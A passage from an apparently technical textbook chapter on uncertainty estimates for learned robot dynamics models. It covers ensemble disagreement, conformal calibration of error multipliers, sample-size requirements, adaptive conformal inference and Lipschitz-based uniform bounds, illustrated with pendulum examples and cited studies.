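Even the ranking can fail when commands are unfamiliar. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five predictors of a simulated running robot that use features extracted from images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 with commands from a controller trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, with random commands. In a follow-up test, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the commands became less familiar. This is worrying for a robust controller,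 because its emergency commands are often unlike the ones in the data. Two other families of models did better in tests that also varied the situations and commands, with overall correlations of 0.78 and 0.42.

Neural ordinary differential equations are networks that, like the pendulum model, predict a system's rate of change. Giampiccolo, Iacca and Marchetti (2026) report in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty* that standard ensembles of these networks risk being overconfident in unfamiliar situations, because the members tend to behave alike.

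Other studies have found ensembles that disagree more outside the training domain, as hoped. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024), the final layers of ten networks that solve partial differential equations brought the predictions together inside the training domain but left them diverse outside it. Chua and colleagues illustrated the same pattern on their sine curve. But diverse predictions can still all be too high or all be too low, as in the pendulum example with straight lines.

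Schmid and colleagues tested ensembles on three artificial problems, with several kinds and levels of noise, and found that the intervals generally contained the true parameters and trajectories. The conditions were favorable. In their main examples, which model an epidemic, they knew the equations and used a network only for the changing transmission rate. They also trained from many starting points and kept only the members that fitted about as well as the best one. When an engineer can write down most of a machine's physics, the networks have less to learn and so fewer ways to make the same error.

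### Making the members disagree

If ensemble members agree only because their design biases them toward the same predictions, engineers can train them to differ. Giampiccolo and colleagues do this in chosen regions of the state space while controlling how well each member fits the training data. According to COSBI's short notice about the work, *Taming Uncertainty in AI Models* (2025), the method uses *mode connectivity*, the observation that paths of well-fitting weights often connect trained networks. The researchers tested it on a predator-prey model, a damped oscillator, the chaotic Lorenz system and a model of cell death with noisy, incomplete measurements. In unfamiliar situations, its uncertainty estimates were more reliable than those of standard ensembles, especially where the standard ensembles were overconfident.

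*Random prior functions* are a simpler way to get diversity among ensemble members. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one at the data points. Away from the data, training doesn't enforce this compensation, and the different fixed networks make the members' predictions differ.

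*Anchored ensembles* use a related idea. The engineer draws a separate set of random weights for each member and penalises the member for moving away from them during training. *DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) compared anchored and plain ensembles on a regression problem with one input, using a calibration error that measures the gap between intended and observed coverage.

| Method | Inside the training range | Outside it |
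|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Anchored ensemble plus error network | 0.066 | 0.080 |

Anchoring more than halved the error outside the training range but barely changed it inside, probably because most of the error there comes from noise, which disagreement doesn't measure. Ataei and Dhiman therefore added a second network, trained to predict the errors of the first. In their simulated robot tests, this combination gave the safest of the controllers they compared. The regression result is encouraging, but it comes from a single one-dimensional problem and doesn't show how well anchoring works for a robot with many state components.

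With forced diversity, the width of the box far from the data depends on the scale of the random weights or on how hard the engineer pushes the members apart. The data can't be used to choose the right scale there because they contain no samples from that region. In the earlier example, random parts that raise σ from 0.014 to 0.20 would put the true value at 1.5σ, but random parts that raise it only to 0.02 would leave the true value at 15σ. Forced diversity also doesn't help with a faulty sensor or a missing state variable, since every member still has to fit the same misleading samples.

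### Testing an ensemble

The basic quantity to test is the ratio of error to σ. For each held-out sample with measured value yᵢ, it is

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(z_i)|}{\sigma(z_i)}$$

and the sample is a miss if rᵢ > k. If process or measurement noise can reach w̄, only an error above kσ + w̄ proves that the true dynamics lie outside the interval.

The engineer should hold out whole runs instead of random samples. Consecutive samples at 100 Hz are nearly identical, so a random split puts close neighbours of every test sample into the training data. Having few runs also makes it hard to tell whether one ensemble is better than another. Singh points out that with four independent trajectories, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided sign test is 1/8, so one ensemble could easily beat another on all four by chance.

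A plot of error against σ on logarithmic axes shows whether σ ranks the errors correctly and whether its scale is right. The ranking is correct if the points rise from left to right. Samples above the line where the error equals kσ are misses, and those below it are covered. Points in the upper left are the most dangerous, because the ensemble members agree there but are wrong. A correlation coefficient alone would not reveal a wrong scale, since multiplying every σ by 0.1 leaves the coefficient unchanged.

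The next step is to count misses by region. Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-out pendulum samples are misses, so coverage is 98%. If 18 of those misses are among the 30 samples beyond 1.7 rad, coverage there is only 40%. Useful variables to group by include angle, speed, command size, motor temperature and σ itself. Small groups give imprecise estimates. Even if all 30 samples beyond 1.7 rad had been covered and were independent, the true miss rate there could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

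The engineer should also check the sample with the largest ratio. Apart from noise, this ratio is a lower limit on any multiplier that could satisfy the calibrated-model assumption. A single sample with a ratio of 21 rules out k = 3, but finding only ratios below 3 would not prove that k = 3 works everywhere. The largest ratio tends to grow with the number of samples, so it needs a benchmark. If the true value behaved like a sixth Gaussian member, about one state in 1,000 would have a ratio above 10.5. A much larger ratio in a test of about 1,000 states suggests a shared bias, and the sample's state and command may help to identify the cause.

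Held-out samples come mostly from ordinary operation, so the engineer also has to search deliberately for bad states. In a simulator, where the true value is available everywhere, an optimiser can look for the state and command with the largest ratio, and it should follow many candidates at once. Luo and Ma search for states where their learned model predicts danger, and they chose a randomised method because repeated runs of gradient descent are likely to end at the same state. Their search would need a different objective for this test, because it uses only the learned model and can't detect where that model is wrong. Exploration methods that seek out high σ have a similar limitation. The method in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* sends the machine where the members disagree, so it is unlikely to visit a region where they agree on a wrong value.

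On a real machine, the engineer can test the ensemble on unfamiliar states by removing a region from the training data. For the pendulum, this could mean deleting all samples beyond 1.2 rad, retraining the ensemble and counting how many measurements between 1.2 and 1.5 rad fall outside ±3σ. If ±3σ fails there, it probably can't be trusted beyond 1.5 rad either. The same count on runs with another payload, a hot motor or a partly drained battery can reveal missing state variables.

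Another test needs no true values. The engineer picks a state where σ is small and trains a rival network to fit all the data as well as the members do, while predicting a value as different as possible from theirs at that state. If the five members predict about 2.00 and a rival that fits equally well predicts 2.30, then the data don't rule out 2.30, and the small σ came from what the members have in common.

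## Calibrating the multiplier on held-out data

Engineers can choose k from the errors an ensemble makes on held-out samples, without assuming anything about the distribution of the members' predictions. The standard method, *split conformal prediction*, trains the model on one part of the data, ranks the model's errors on the other part and uses the ranking to set an error bound.

### From scores to a multiplier

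Before training, the engineer sets aside n samples, called the *calibration set*. After training, the engineer computes a *score* for each of them:

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(z_i)|}{\sigma(z_i)+c}$$

Here yᵢ is the measured value and c is a small positive constant, the *floor*. For an allowed miss rate α, the multiplier k is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the n scores and the score of a new sample (Z, Y) are exchangeable, then

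$$\Pr\big[\,|Y-\mu(Z)|\le k\,(\sigma(Z)+c)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, state this theorem for a model that stays fixed after training, with the probability taken over both the calibration set and the new sample. The proof is the ranking argument from the previous chapter on multipliers. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The average coverage guarantee holds however poor σ is, but a σ that has little to do with the errors makes the intervals wide.

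The floor keeps the scores finite where all members agree. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026), which calibrates ensembles that map functions to functions, also adds a small constant to the ensemble standard deviation. The engineer should fix c before looking at the calibration scores, because choosing c to make k small would treat the calibration samples differently from the new sample.

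Here are nine made-up calibration samples for the pendulum's acceleration, sorted by score, with c = 0.05. The first and last are the states at 0.5 and 1.8 rad from the earlier example.

| Sample | Error | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5 rad) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
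| 7 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| 9 (1.8 rad) | 1.33 | 0.14 | 7.0 |

For 80% coverage the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so k = 3.2. The interval at 0.5 rad is then ±0.77, and the one at 1.8 rad is ±0.61, which misses the true value. For 90% coverage the rank is 9, so k = 7.0. The interval at 1.8 rad then contains the true value, but the one at 0.5 rad widens to ±1.68. For 95% coverage the rank would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so no finite k guarantees that coverage.

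Without σ, the engineer would rank the raw errors. The eighth smallest is 1.28, so the 80% interval would be ±1.28 at every state. Dividing the errors by σ before ranking them gives the same width where σ is 0.35 but only ±0.19 where σ is 0.01. The constant-width set that left the pendulum without a robust safe set was also wider than necessary where σ was small. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adds that a planner can't steer towards better-known states if its error bound is the same everywhere.

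The scale in the denominator doesn't have to come from an ensemble. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) and *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) train a separate network to predict how large the model's error is at each state and command, and in which directions. For a single component with error e and predicted scale s, the training loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{e^2}{s^2}+\ln s^2\Big)$$

which is smallest at s = |e|. Neither paper trusts the network's scale as it stands, and both use calibration to set the final size of the error set. Such a network can learn a bias that all ensemble members share, but only in regions with samples that reveal the bias.

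For a box with several components, one score can cover all of them. With a single command u, it is the largest value over the components i of

$$\frac{|y_i-\mu_i(x,u)|}{\sigma_{1i}(x)+\sigma_{2i}(x)\,|u|+c_i}$$

The resulting k applies to the whole box, so the engineer doesn't have to divide α among the components. Computing this score requires only the total error at the recorded command, not separate errors in drift and gain. The total error is enough for the game because the opponent can reproduce any total error within the box's allowance. The recorded commands still have to resemble the ones the controller will use.

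### How many samples

The required rank must not exceed n. Hsu and Tsukamoto give the resulting minimum:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For 99.73% coverage, the minimum is 0.9973/0.0027 = 369.4, so the engineer needs at least 370 samples. With 369, k is infinite. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the infinite margin in its formula. This is good practice because software that silently returns the largest score would hide the shortage. With exactly 370 samples, k is the largest of the 370 scores, so a single bad sample sets the width of every interval.

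The theorem averages over calibration sets. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the coverage for one particular set follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage}\ \sim\ \text{Beta}(m,\ n+1-m),\qquad m=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 370 held-out samples and a target of 99.73%, the coverage has a 37% chance of falling below the target and a 5% chance of falling below 99.2%. At 99.2% coverage, the miss rate is 0.8%, about three times the intended 0.27%. With 1,000 samples and a target of 95%, the coverage has a 90% chance of being between 93.8% and 96.1%.

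An engineer who wants a statement about the calibration set in hand can use the largest score and ask for more samples. If new samples exceed some threshold with probability more than ε, the chance that N independent scores all stay below that threshold is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The largest score therefore has a miss rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

$$(1-\epsilon)^N\le\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

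For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, N is 1,375. This is the simplest case of the *scenario approach*, which derives guarantees for a design from the number of random cases it has satisfied.

| Coverage | Samples for the average guarantee | Samples for confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 132 |
| 95% | 19 | 270 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,375 |
| 99.73% | 370 | 5,110 |

Some papers use a looser formula. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), for example, gets the same kind of guarantee by calibrating at a stricter miss rate, α − √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where δ is the allowed chance of an unlucky calibration set. For a 1% miss rate and a δ of one in a million, this takes 69,078 samples instead of 1,375. The formula is convenient for moderate targets such as 90%, but a poor choice for rare failures.

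All these numbers are for independent samples, so 1,375 consecutive samples, which a 100 Hz controller records in under 14 seconds, are not enough.

### Recalibrating a network

Curi and colleagues wrote that engineers can recalibrate a neural network to satisfy the calibrated-model assumption. Papers on learned dynamics usually refer to the recalibration method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018), which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies on held-out data. If 80% of the measured values lie below the model's predicted 95% quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. It learns a similar correction for every probability level. For a model that outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the correction replaces the multiplier on σ at each level with a better one, which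 is the same at every state.

The correction can make the frequencies right on average but leave whole regions uncovered. Suppose 97% of the pendulum samples have errors below σ, and the other 3%, which are all the samples beyond 1.7 rad, have errors of 9σ. The recalibrated 95% interval has a multiplier of at most 1, so it misses every sample beyond 1.7 rad. More held-out data from the same source would give about the same multiplier. Recalibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the calibrated-model assumption holds. *UNIQ* (2026), which learns controllers from recorded data, correctly describes its calibrated factor as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state.

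Using the largest score as k comes closer. The largest score approaches the smallest valid multiplier as the dataset grows, provided that the measurements are free of noise, the ratio of error to σ + c is continuous, and the samples come from the whole region. With a finite dataset, the ratio could still exceed the largest score between samples. The assumption of Curi and colleagues must also hold in every episode of learning, but the scores no longer apply once the algorithm refits the model.

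### Coverage at every state

A better calibration method can't close this gap without further assumptions. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) discusses methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Earlier work had shown that such methods must produce intervals of infinite expected length if the inputs are continuous.

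Suppose a method with this property outputs a finite interval at some state. We could move the true value far outside that interval, but only in a neighbourhood of the state so small that the calibration samples almost certainly miss it. The method would then receive the same data and output the same interval, which would be wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A method that works for all distributions has to allow for this one, so its interval can't be finite. Ruling out such jumps in the dynamics requires an assumption about the machine, even though they may be physically absurd.

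Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, coverage within every region that contains at least a given share of the draws. They found that no method can do much better than raising the average coverage until it guarantees coverage in each of these regions. If the states beyond 1.7 rad make up 3% of the draws and the engineer wants 95% coverage there, the overall miss rate must be at most 5% of 3%, or 0.15%. This takes at least 666 calibration samples.

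If the engineer defines the regions in advance, calibrating each one separately is more efficient. Each region gets its own k and its own average guarantee, but needs its own samples. The 30 held-out samples beyond 1.7 rad in the earlier example could support coverage of at most 30/31, or 96.8%. A target of 99.73% would take 370 samples there, many of them close to a fall.

The safety theorem in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* assumes that coverage holds for every fixed starting state, but ordinary calibration only provides coverage on average. The method calibrates on 1,000 simulated runs, with a target coverage of 90%, and then checks 2,000 new starting states. If all 2,000 pass, its formula gives a lower bound of 97.0% on the share of starting states that pass. Multiplying this by 0.9 to account for errors in the model gives 87.3%, and a further factor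 of 0.95 for the confidence level reduces it to 82.9%.

Xu and colleagues fix this by subtracting the miss rate instead of multiplying by the coverage. Subtraction needs only average coverage and is valid however the two kinds of failure overlap. In this example, 97.0% minus 10 percentage points is 87.0%, almost the same as the 87.3% from multiplying.

### Feedback breaks exchangeability

Calibration samples and new samples are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Samples from a running controller are not independent, and their distribution generally differs from that of the calibration samples.

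Each state follows from the one before, so errors come in clusters. The TurtleBot's roughly 12,000 samples came from only 120 drives. If the model's error depends mostly on something that stays constant during a drive, such as battery charge, the dataset contains closer to 120 independent errors than 12,000.

The controller also determines which states the machine visits. In an earlier example, intervals had 98% coverage overall but only 40% beyond 1.7 rad. If a new controller keeps the pendulum beyond 1.7 rad for 30% of the time instead of 3%, overall coverage drops to about 82%, although neither the model nor the pendulum has changed. Optimising a controller on the model may even steer the pendulum towards states where the model's errors make the controller look better than it is.

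Recalibrating with data from the new controller is circular, because the new data give a new k, which changes the controller and therefore the states it visits and the data it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this problem for a car that plans around a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't represent people facing a car that accelerates.

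### Scoring whole runs

The engineer can handle dependence between steps by treating each complete run as one sample, scored by its largest score at any step. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the interval holds at every step of the new run with probability at least 1 − α. Because n now counts runs, 99.73% coverage requires at least 370 of them. The guarantee covers the new run only up to the length of the calibration runs.

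Scoring whole runs doesn't remove the circularity, since the calibration runs must come from the controller that will use the result. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses a feedback law that doesn't contain the calibrated bound, so the controller can be finished before it is used to collect calibration runs. The bound is then used to compute a tube around the planned path. If a planner picks different paths because of the tube, the new runs may again differ from the calibration runs.

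A robust controller depends on k, so the engineer has to choose a provisional k before testing it with that controller. The engineer then computes the controller, freezes both and tests them on fresh runs. If 299 independent runs stay inside the box at every step, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such runs leave it. If the test fails, the engineer has to change k, recompute the controller and test both on new runs, and should adjust the confidence level for the repeated attempts.

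#### Four simulated systems with one constant bound

Hsu and Tsukamoto score whole runs by the largest norm of the model error, without dividing by σ, so their bound q is the same at every state. For a pendulum, they use a function V that measures the squared distance from the upright position, with different weights for angle and speed. The controller picks the smallest torque that satisfies

$$\nabla V\cdot\hat f(x,u)+c_3V(x)+\|\nabla V\|\,q\ \le\ 0$$

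where f̂ is the learned model and c₃ is the required rate of decay. The last term is the most that an error of size q can add to the rate of change of V. If the real error stays below q throughout the run, V shrinks at least exponentially. For the other systems they use the same kind of allowance, in two cases with a control barrier function instead of V.

They learned each model by regression on a list of candidate functions, such as powers and products of the pendulum's angle and speed.

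| System | Length of run | Target coverage | Calibrated bound q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 s | 90% | 0.196 |
| Car following another car | 5 s | 95% | 0.102 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | 10 s | 90% | 0.554 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 5 s | 95% | 0.144 |

The simulated pendulum has the same mass and length as the one in the earlier examples, so if the whole error of 0.196 were in the acceleration, offsetting it would take only 0.065 N·m of torque. From 30 random starting states, the controller with the bound brought the pendulum towards upright at the required rate, while the version without it didn't always do so. In the car-following test, also from 30 starting states, the controller with the bound kept a safe distance and the one without it came too close. The comparison shows that even a small allowance can matter. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because 30 successes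 out of 30 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of 90.5%, below the 95% target for the car.

With the constant bound, no torque satisfies the decrease condition at some states close to upright. The torque has no immediate effect on V at these states, so the drift alone has to decrease it. That decrease shrinks with the square of the distance from upright, while the allowance for model error shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so close enough to upright the decrease is too small. Hsu and Tsukamoto collect a second set of runs with the finished controller and use them to calibrate the size of the violation. The guarantee then limits how far the pendulum can be from upright but no longer ensures that it converges.

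Their theorem assumes that the calibration runs are exchangeable with runs of the final controller. That controller contains q, so the calibration runs used to determine q must have come from a different controller, and the assumption needs a separate justification.

#### Robots with up to 28 state components

Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, use calibration to predict where a robot can be at each step of a planned movement. A neural network translates the state into a longer list of numbers that evolves almost linearly, such as 24 numbers for a quadcopter with 12 state components. The linear model makes it fast to compute a box of reachable states for each step, and calibration adds a margin for the model's error.

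The margin varies with the step and the component. From a separate set of runs, Nath and colleagues record the largest error e_max for each step t and component j. The score of a calibration run is then

$$R=\max_{t,j}\ \frac{|e_{t,j}|}{e^{\max}_{t,j}+c}$$

and the margin is the calibrated k times the denominator. The denominator does the job of σ here, widening the margin late in the run and for components that are hard to predict. It doesn't depend on the robot's state.

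Each simulated robot had 100 calibration runs, and a new run counted as covered only if it stayed inside the boxes at every step.

| Robot | State components | Steps | Target | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| Quadcopter in a plane | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| Quadcopter in space | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% |
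| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% |

With 100 runs and a target of 99%, k is the largest of the 100 scores. For one calibration set, the margin alone would therefore have a 37% chance of covering less than 99% of runs and a 5% chance of covering less than 97.0%. The observed coverage was higher, at least in part because the boxes already allow for every possible starting state before the margin is added. For the quadcopter in space, the whole computation took 0.7 seconds, while an earlier method that bounded the network's predictions directly took 36 minutes.

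The exchangeability assumption is convincing in this experiment because Nath and colleagues fix the controller before calibration and draw the planned movements and starting states at random from the same distribution for calibration and testing. They can also calibrate once for all movements from the same planner instead of separately for each movement, but this made the boxes larger for all five robots. The guarantee would no longer apply if an operator asked for movements that the planner rarely produces.

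### Weighting the calibration samples

If some calibration samples resemble the new situation more than others, the engineer can give them more weight. Each sample i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and k becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Hsu and Tsukamoto quote the resulting guarantee:

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_i\tilde w_i\,d_i,\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

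The number dᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when sample i and the new sample are swapped. It is zero if they are exchangeable. If all dᵢ are 0.02, a target of 95% becomes a guarantee of about 93%. For a target of 99.73%, the same shift allows a miss rate more than eight times the intended rate.

The theorem accounts for distribution shift through the dᵢ, but an engineer rarely knows their values, and without a limit on them it guarantees no useful level of coverage. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If only 20 of 1,000 samples resemble the new situation and the rest get zero weight, the highest possible coverage target is 20/21, or 95.2%.

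*Safety Beyond the Training Data* uses weighting to get an error bound that varies with state and command in a robust predictive controller. Its score is based on the assumption that the error changes smoothly, so that nearby states have similar errors. This assumption about the dynamics is plausible for many machines, but a bound that holds everywhere would need a numerical limit on how quickly the error can change.

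Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the unknown shift with a calculated bound. After each update of the car's plan, they enlarge the calibrated radius around the pedestrian's predicted path by the most that the change of plan could move the pedestrian. If changing the car's acceleration by 1 m/s² can move the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m, and the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.2 m/s², they add 0.1 m. This gives a guarantee for every update instead of only after the process has settled. The method requires a first plan that is known to be safe. It also requires Lipschitz constants for the pedestrian's behaviour, which are hard to justify. Deviations can also compound over time, so one that can grow by 10% per step can grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

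### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive methods drop exchangeability and correct the interval as errors come in. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) change the miss rate used for calibration after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the measured value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the correction. A miss lowers αₜ, so the next interval is wider. After a run of hits the intervals become narrower again. For any sequence of data, the observed miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

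$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With α and α₁ at 5% and γ = 0.01, this bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.1 after 100,000. At 100 Hz, the miss rate could therefore be almost 15% over the first ten seconds, and its upper limit takes about 17 minutes to fall close to 5%.

The guarantee covers only how often the intervals miss. A method could satisfy it with infinitely wide intervals on 95% of the steps and empty ones on the rest. Real methods behave better, but their misses may still cluster when accuracy matters most, and they correct for a miss only after it happens.

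Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply the idea to a learned safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. Their method adjusts the threshold for overriding the main controller and limits the long-run rate at which it misjudges the uncertainty. They describe this as a soft rather than hard safety guarantee. On a simulated car and a standard safety benchmark, the method led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations.

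A simpler adaptive method recalibrates on a sliding window of the most recent samples. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applies this method to a real seven-joint robot arm controlled 1,000 times per second. It estimates how fast the disturbance acting on the arm can change, with a target coverage of 90%. When the arm had to stay behind a virtual wall, controllers without an error bound let it cross. The adaptive bound kept the arm behind the wall and was less conservative than fixed bounds calibrated in advance.

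Their guarantee assumes exchangeability within the window, and one of their experiments shows how this can fail. When they attached a partly filled water bottle to the moving arm, the disturbance began to vary much more. Just after such a change, most samples in the window are still from before it. They also conclude that the arm stays safe with probability at least 90%, which doesn't follow from 90% coverage at each step. At 1,000 steps per second, that coverage allows about 100 misses every second.

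### Noise in the measured values

Calibration compares predictions with measurements, so its guarantee covers the next measurement, not f. The gap between the two is large when the engineer has to compute rates of change from sensor readings. If a pendulum's speed readings are accurate to ±0.005 rad/s and come every 0.01 seconds, the acceleration computed from two consecutive readings can be wrong by 1 rad/s². That is more than most of the model errors in the nine-sample example, so k would mainly reflect sensor error. Using readings 0.1 seconds apart reduces this error to 0.1 rad/s², but it averages the acceleration over a longer movement.

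Hsu and Tsukamoto assume noise-free calibration data. Liu, Zhang and Lin compute the disturbance from measured accelerations, then find its rate of change by dividing the difference between two noisy values by 0.001 seconds, which amplifies the noise. They accept this because their smoother estimate of the disturbance could understate how fast it changes.

Measurement noise usually makes the interval wider than necessary, but it can also hide misses. Suppose the noise is equally likely to push a reading up or down, whatever the state and the model's error. If f lies above the interval, the reading can fall inside only when the noise pushes it down, which happens at most half the time. At least half of the misses therefore show up in the readings, and an interval that misses 5% of the readings misses f at most 10% of the time. To keep the original α, an engineer who knows that the noise never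 exceeds w̄ can use the score

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(z_i)|+\bar w}{\sigma(z_i)+c}$$

since the error relative to f can't be larger than this numerator.

By contrast, the engineer should leave process noise in the scores. A gust that pushes the pendulum changes its actual next state, so the controller has to allow for it. The calibration runs therefore need gusts as frequent and as strong as those the pendulum will meet in operation.

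## Bounds that hold at every state

Calibration alone can't guarantee coverage at every state, because the true dynamics could contain a tall, narrow bump between two samples without changing any recording. A uniform bound therefore needs an assumption that rules out such bumps, and the simplest is a Lipschitz constant.

### From one sample to its neighbourhood

Let L_f be a Lipschitz constant for one component of f, and L_μ one for the mean prediction μ. At a recorded pair of state and command zᵢ, the sensors measured yᵢ, with noise of at most w̄. The error at a new point z then splits into three parts:

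$$|f(z)-\mu(z)|\ \le\ \underbrace{|f(z)-f(z_i)|}_{\le\,L_f\|z-z_i\|}+\underbrace{|f(z_i)-\mu(z_i)|}_{\le\,|y_i-\mu(z_i)|+\bar w}+\underbrace{|\mu(z_i)-\mu(z)|}_{\le\,L_\mu\|z-z_i\|}$$

This holds for every sample, so the engineer can use the one that gives the smallest value, as *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) does:

$$\eta(z)=\min_i\Big\{|y_i-\mu(z_i)|+\bar w+(L_f+L_\mu)\,\|z-z_i\|\Big\}$$

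If L_f and w̄ are correct, this is a deterministic uniform bound, no matter how the engineer collected the samples. Conformal prediction needs exchangeable samples not used in training, but this bound also works with training samples, consecutive samples and samples from any controller.

For the frictionless pendulum at rest with the motor off, L_f is 14.7 per radian. Suppose L_μ is 15 and the noise is at most 0.1 rad/s². The table gives the bound at the two states from the first example, using made-up nearest samples.

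| Angle | Error at nearest sample | Distance to it | η | 3σ | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 rad | 0.05 | 0.01 rad | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 rad | 0.70 | 0.10 rad | 3.77 | 0.42 | 27 |

The true error at 1.8 rad is 1.33 rad/s², which η covers and 3σ doesn't.

The last column shows how to check a kσ box. The box is certain to contain the true value wherever kσ(z) ≥ η(z), so certifying it requires k to be at least η(z)/σ(z), which varies from state to state. Here k = 3 passes at 0.5 rad and fails at 1.8 rad. Failing the check doesn't prove the box wrong, because η may be larger than the real error. Certifying both states with a single k requires k = 27, which widens the interval at 0.5 rad to ±5.1, so it is better to give the controller η itself, and the guarantee then doesn't depend on σ.

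Adding the two constants can be wasteful. If f and μ rise steeply together, their difference may hardly change. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, therefore use a single Lipschitz constant L for the error f − μ. They also replace the bound at each point by one number for a whole region:

$$\epsilon=L\,b+e$$

Here b is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample, and e is the largest error at a sample. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, so ε is 0.19. The disadvantage is that physics can supply a constant for f but not for f − μ, which depends on how the training went.

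### The number of samples

The bound is tight only near samples, and the number of samples needed to be near every point grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if an engineer scales every input to run from 0 to 1, divides each axis into steps of 0.05 and places one sample at the centre of every cell, d inputs require 20^d samples.

| Inputs | Samples | Largest distance to a sample | Recording time at 100 Hz |
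|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.043 | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.050 | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.087 | 1.3 million years |

If the two constants add up to 2, the distance term in four dimensions is at most 0.1. Halving this term takes 16 times as many samples in four dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. The pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), but a quadcopter has twelve state components plus its commands.

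Real machines also don't visit the cell centres in order. Random sampling from the four-dimensional cube takes about two million samples on average to put at least one in every cell. Even then, the nearest sample can be 0.1 away instead of 0.05.

Engineers can reduce the number of inputs by using what they know about the machine. On a level, uniform floor, the TurtleBot's motion doesn't depend on its position, so they can leave the two position coordinates out of the model. This reduces the inputs from five to three and the grid from 3.2 million points to 8,000.

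### Finding a Lipschitz constant

For the pendulum, the equation of motion gives L_f = 3g/(2l), so an engineer who knows the rod's length to within 10% can safely use 16.4. Some other machines have no finite L_f, such as those with dry friction in their joints or walking robots, whose velocity changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. The bound doesn't apply across such jumps.

Without an equation, engineers estimate the Lipschitz constant from data. The steepest slope between any two noise-free samples is only a lower bound on the constant, so Knuth and colleagues extrapolate. They draw many batches of sample pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. Their estimate of the constant is the fitted upper end plus a statistical margin for a chosen confidence ρ.

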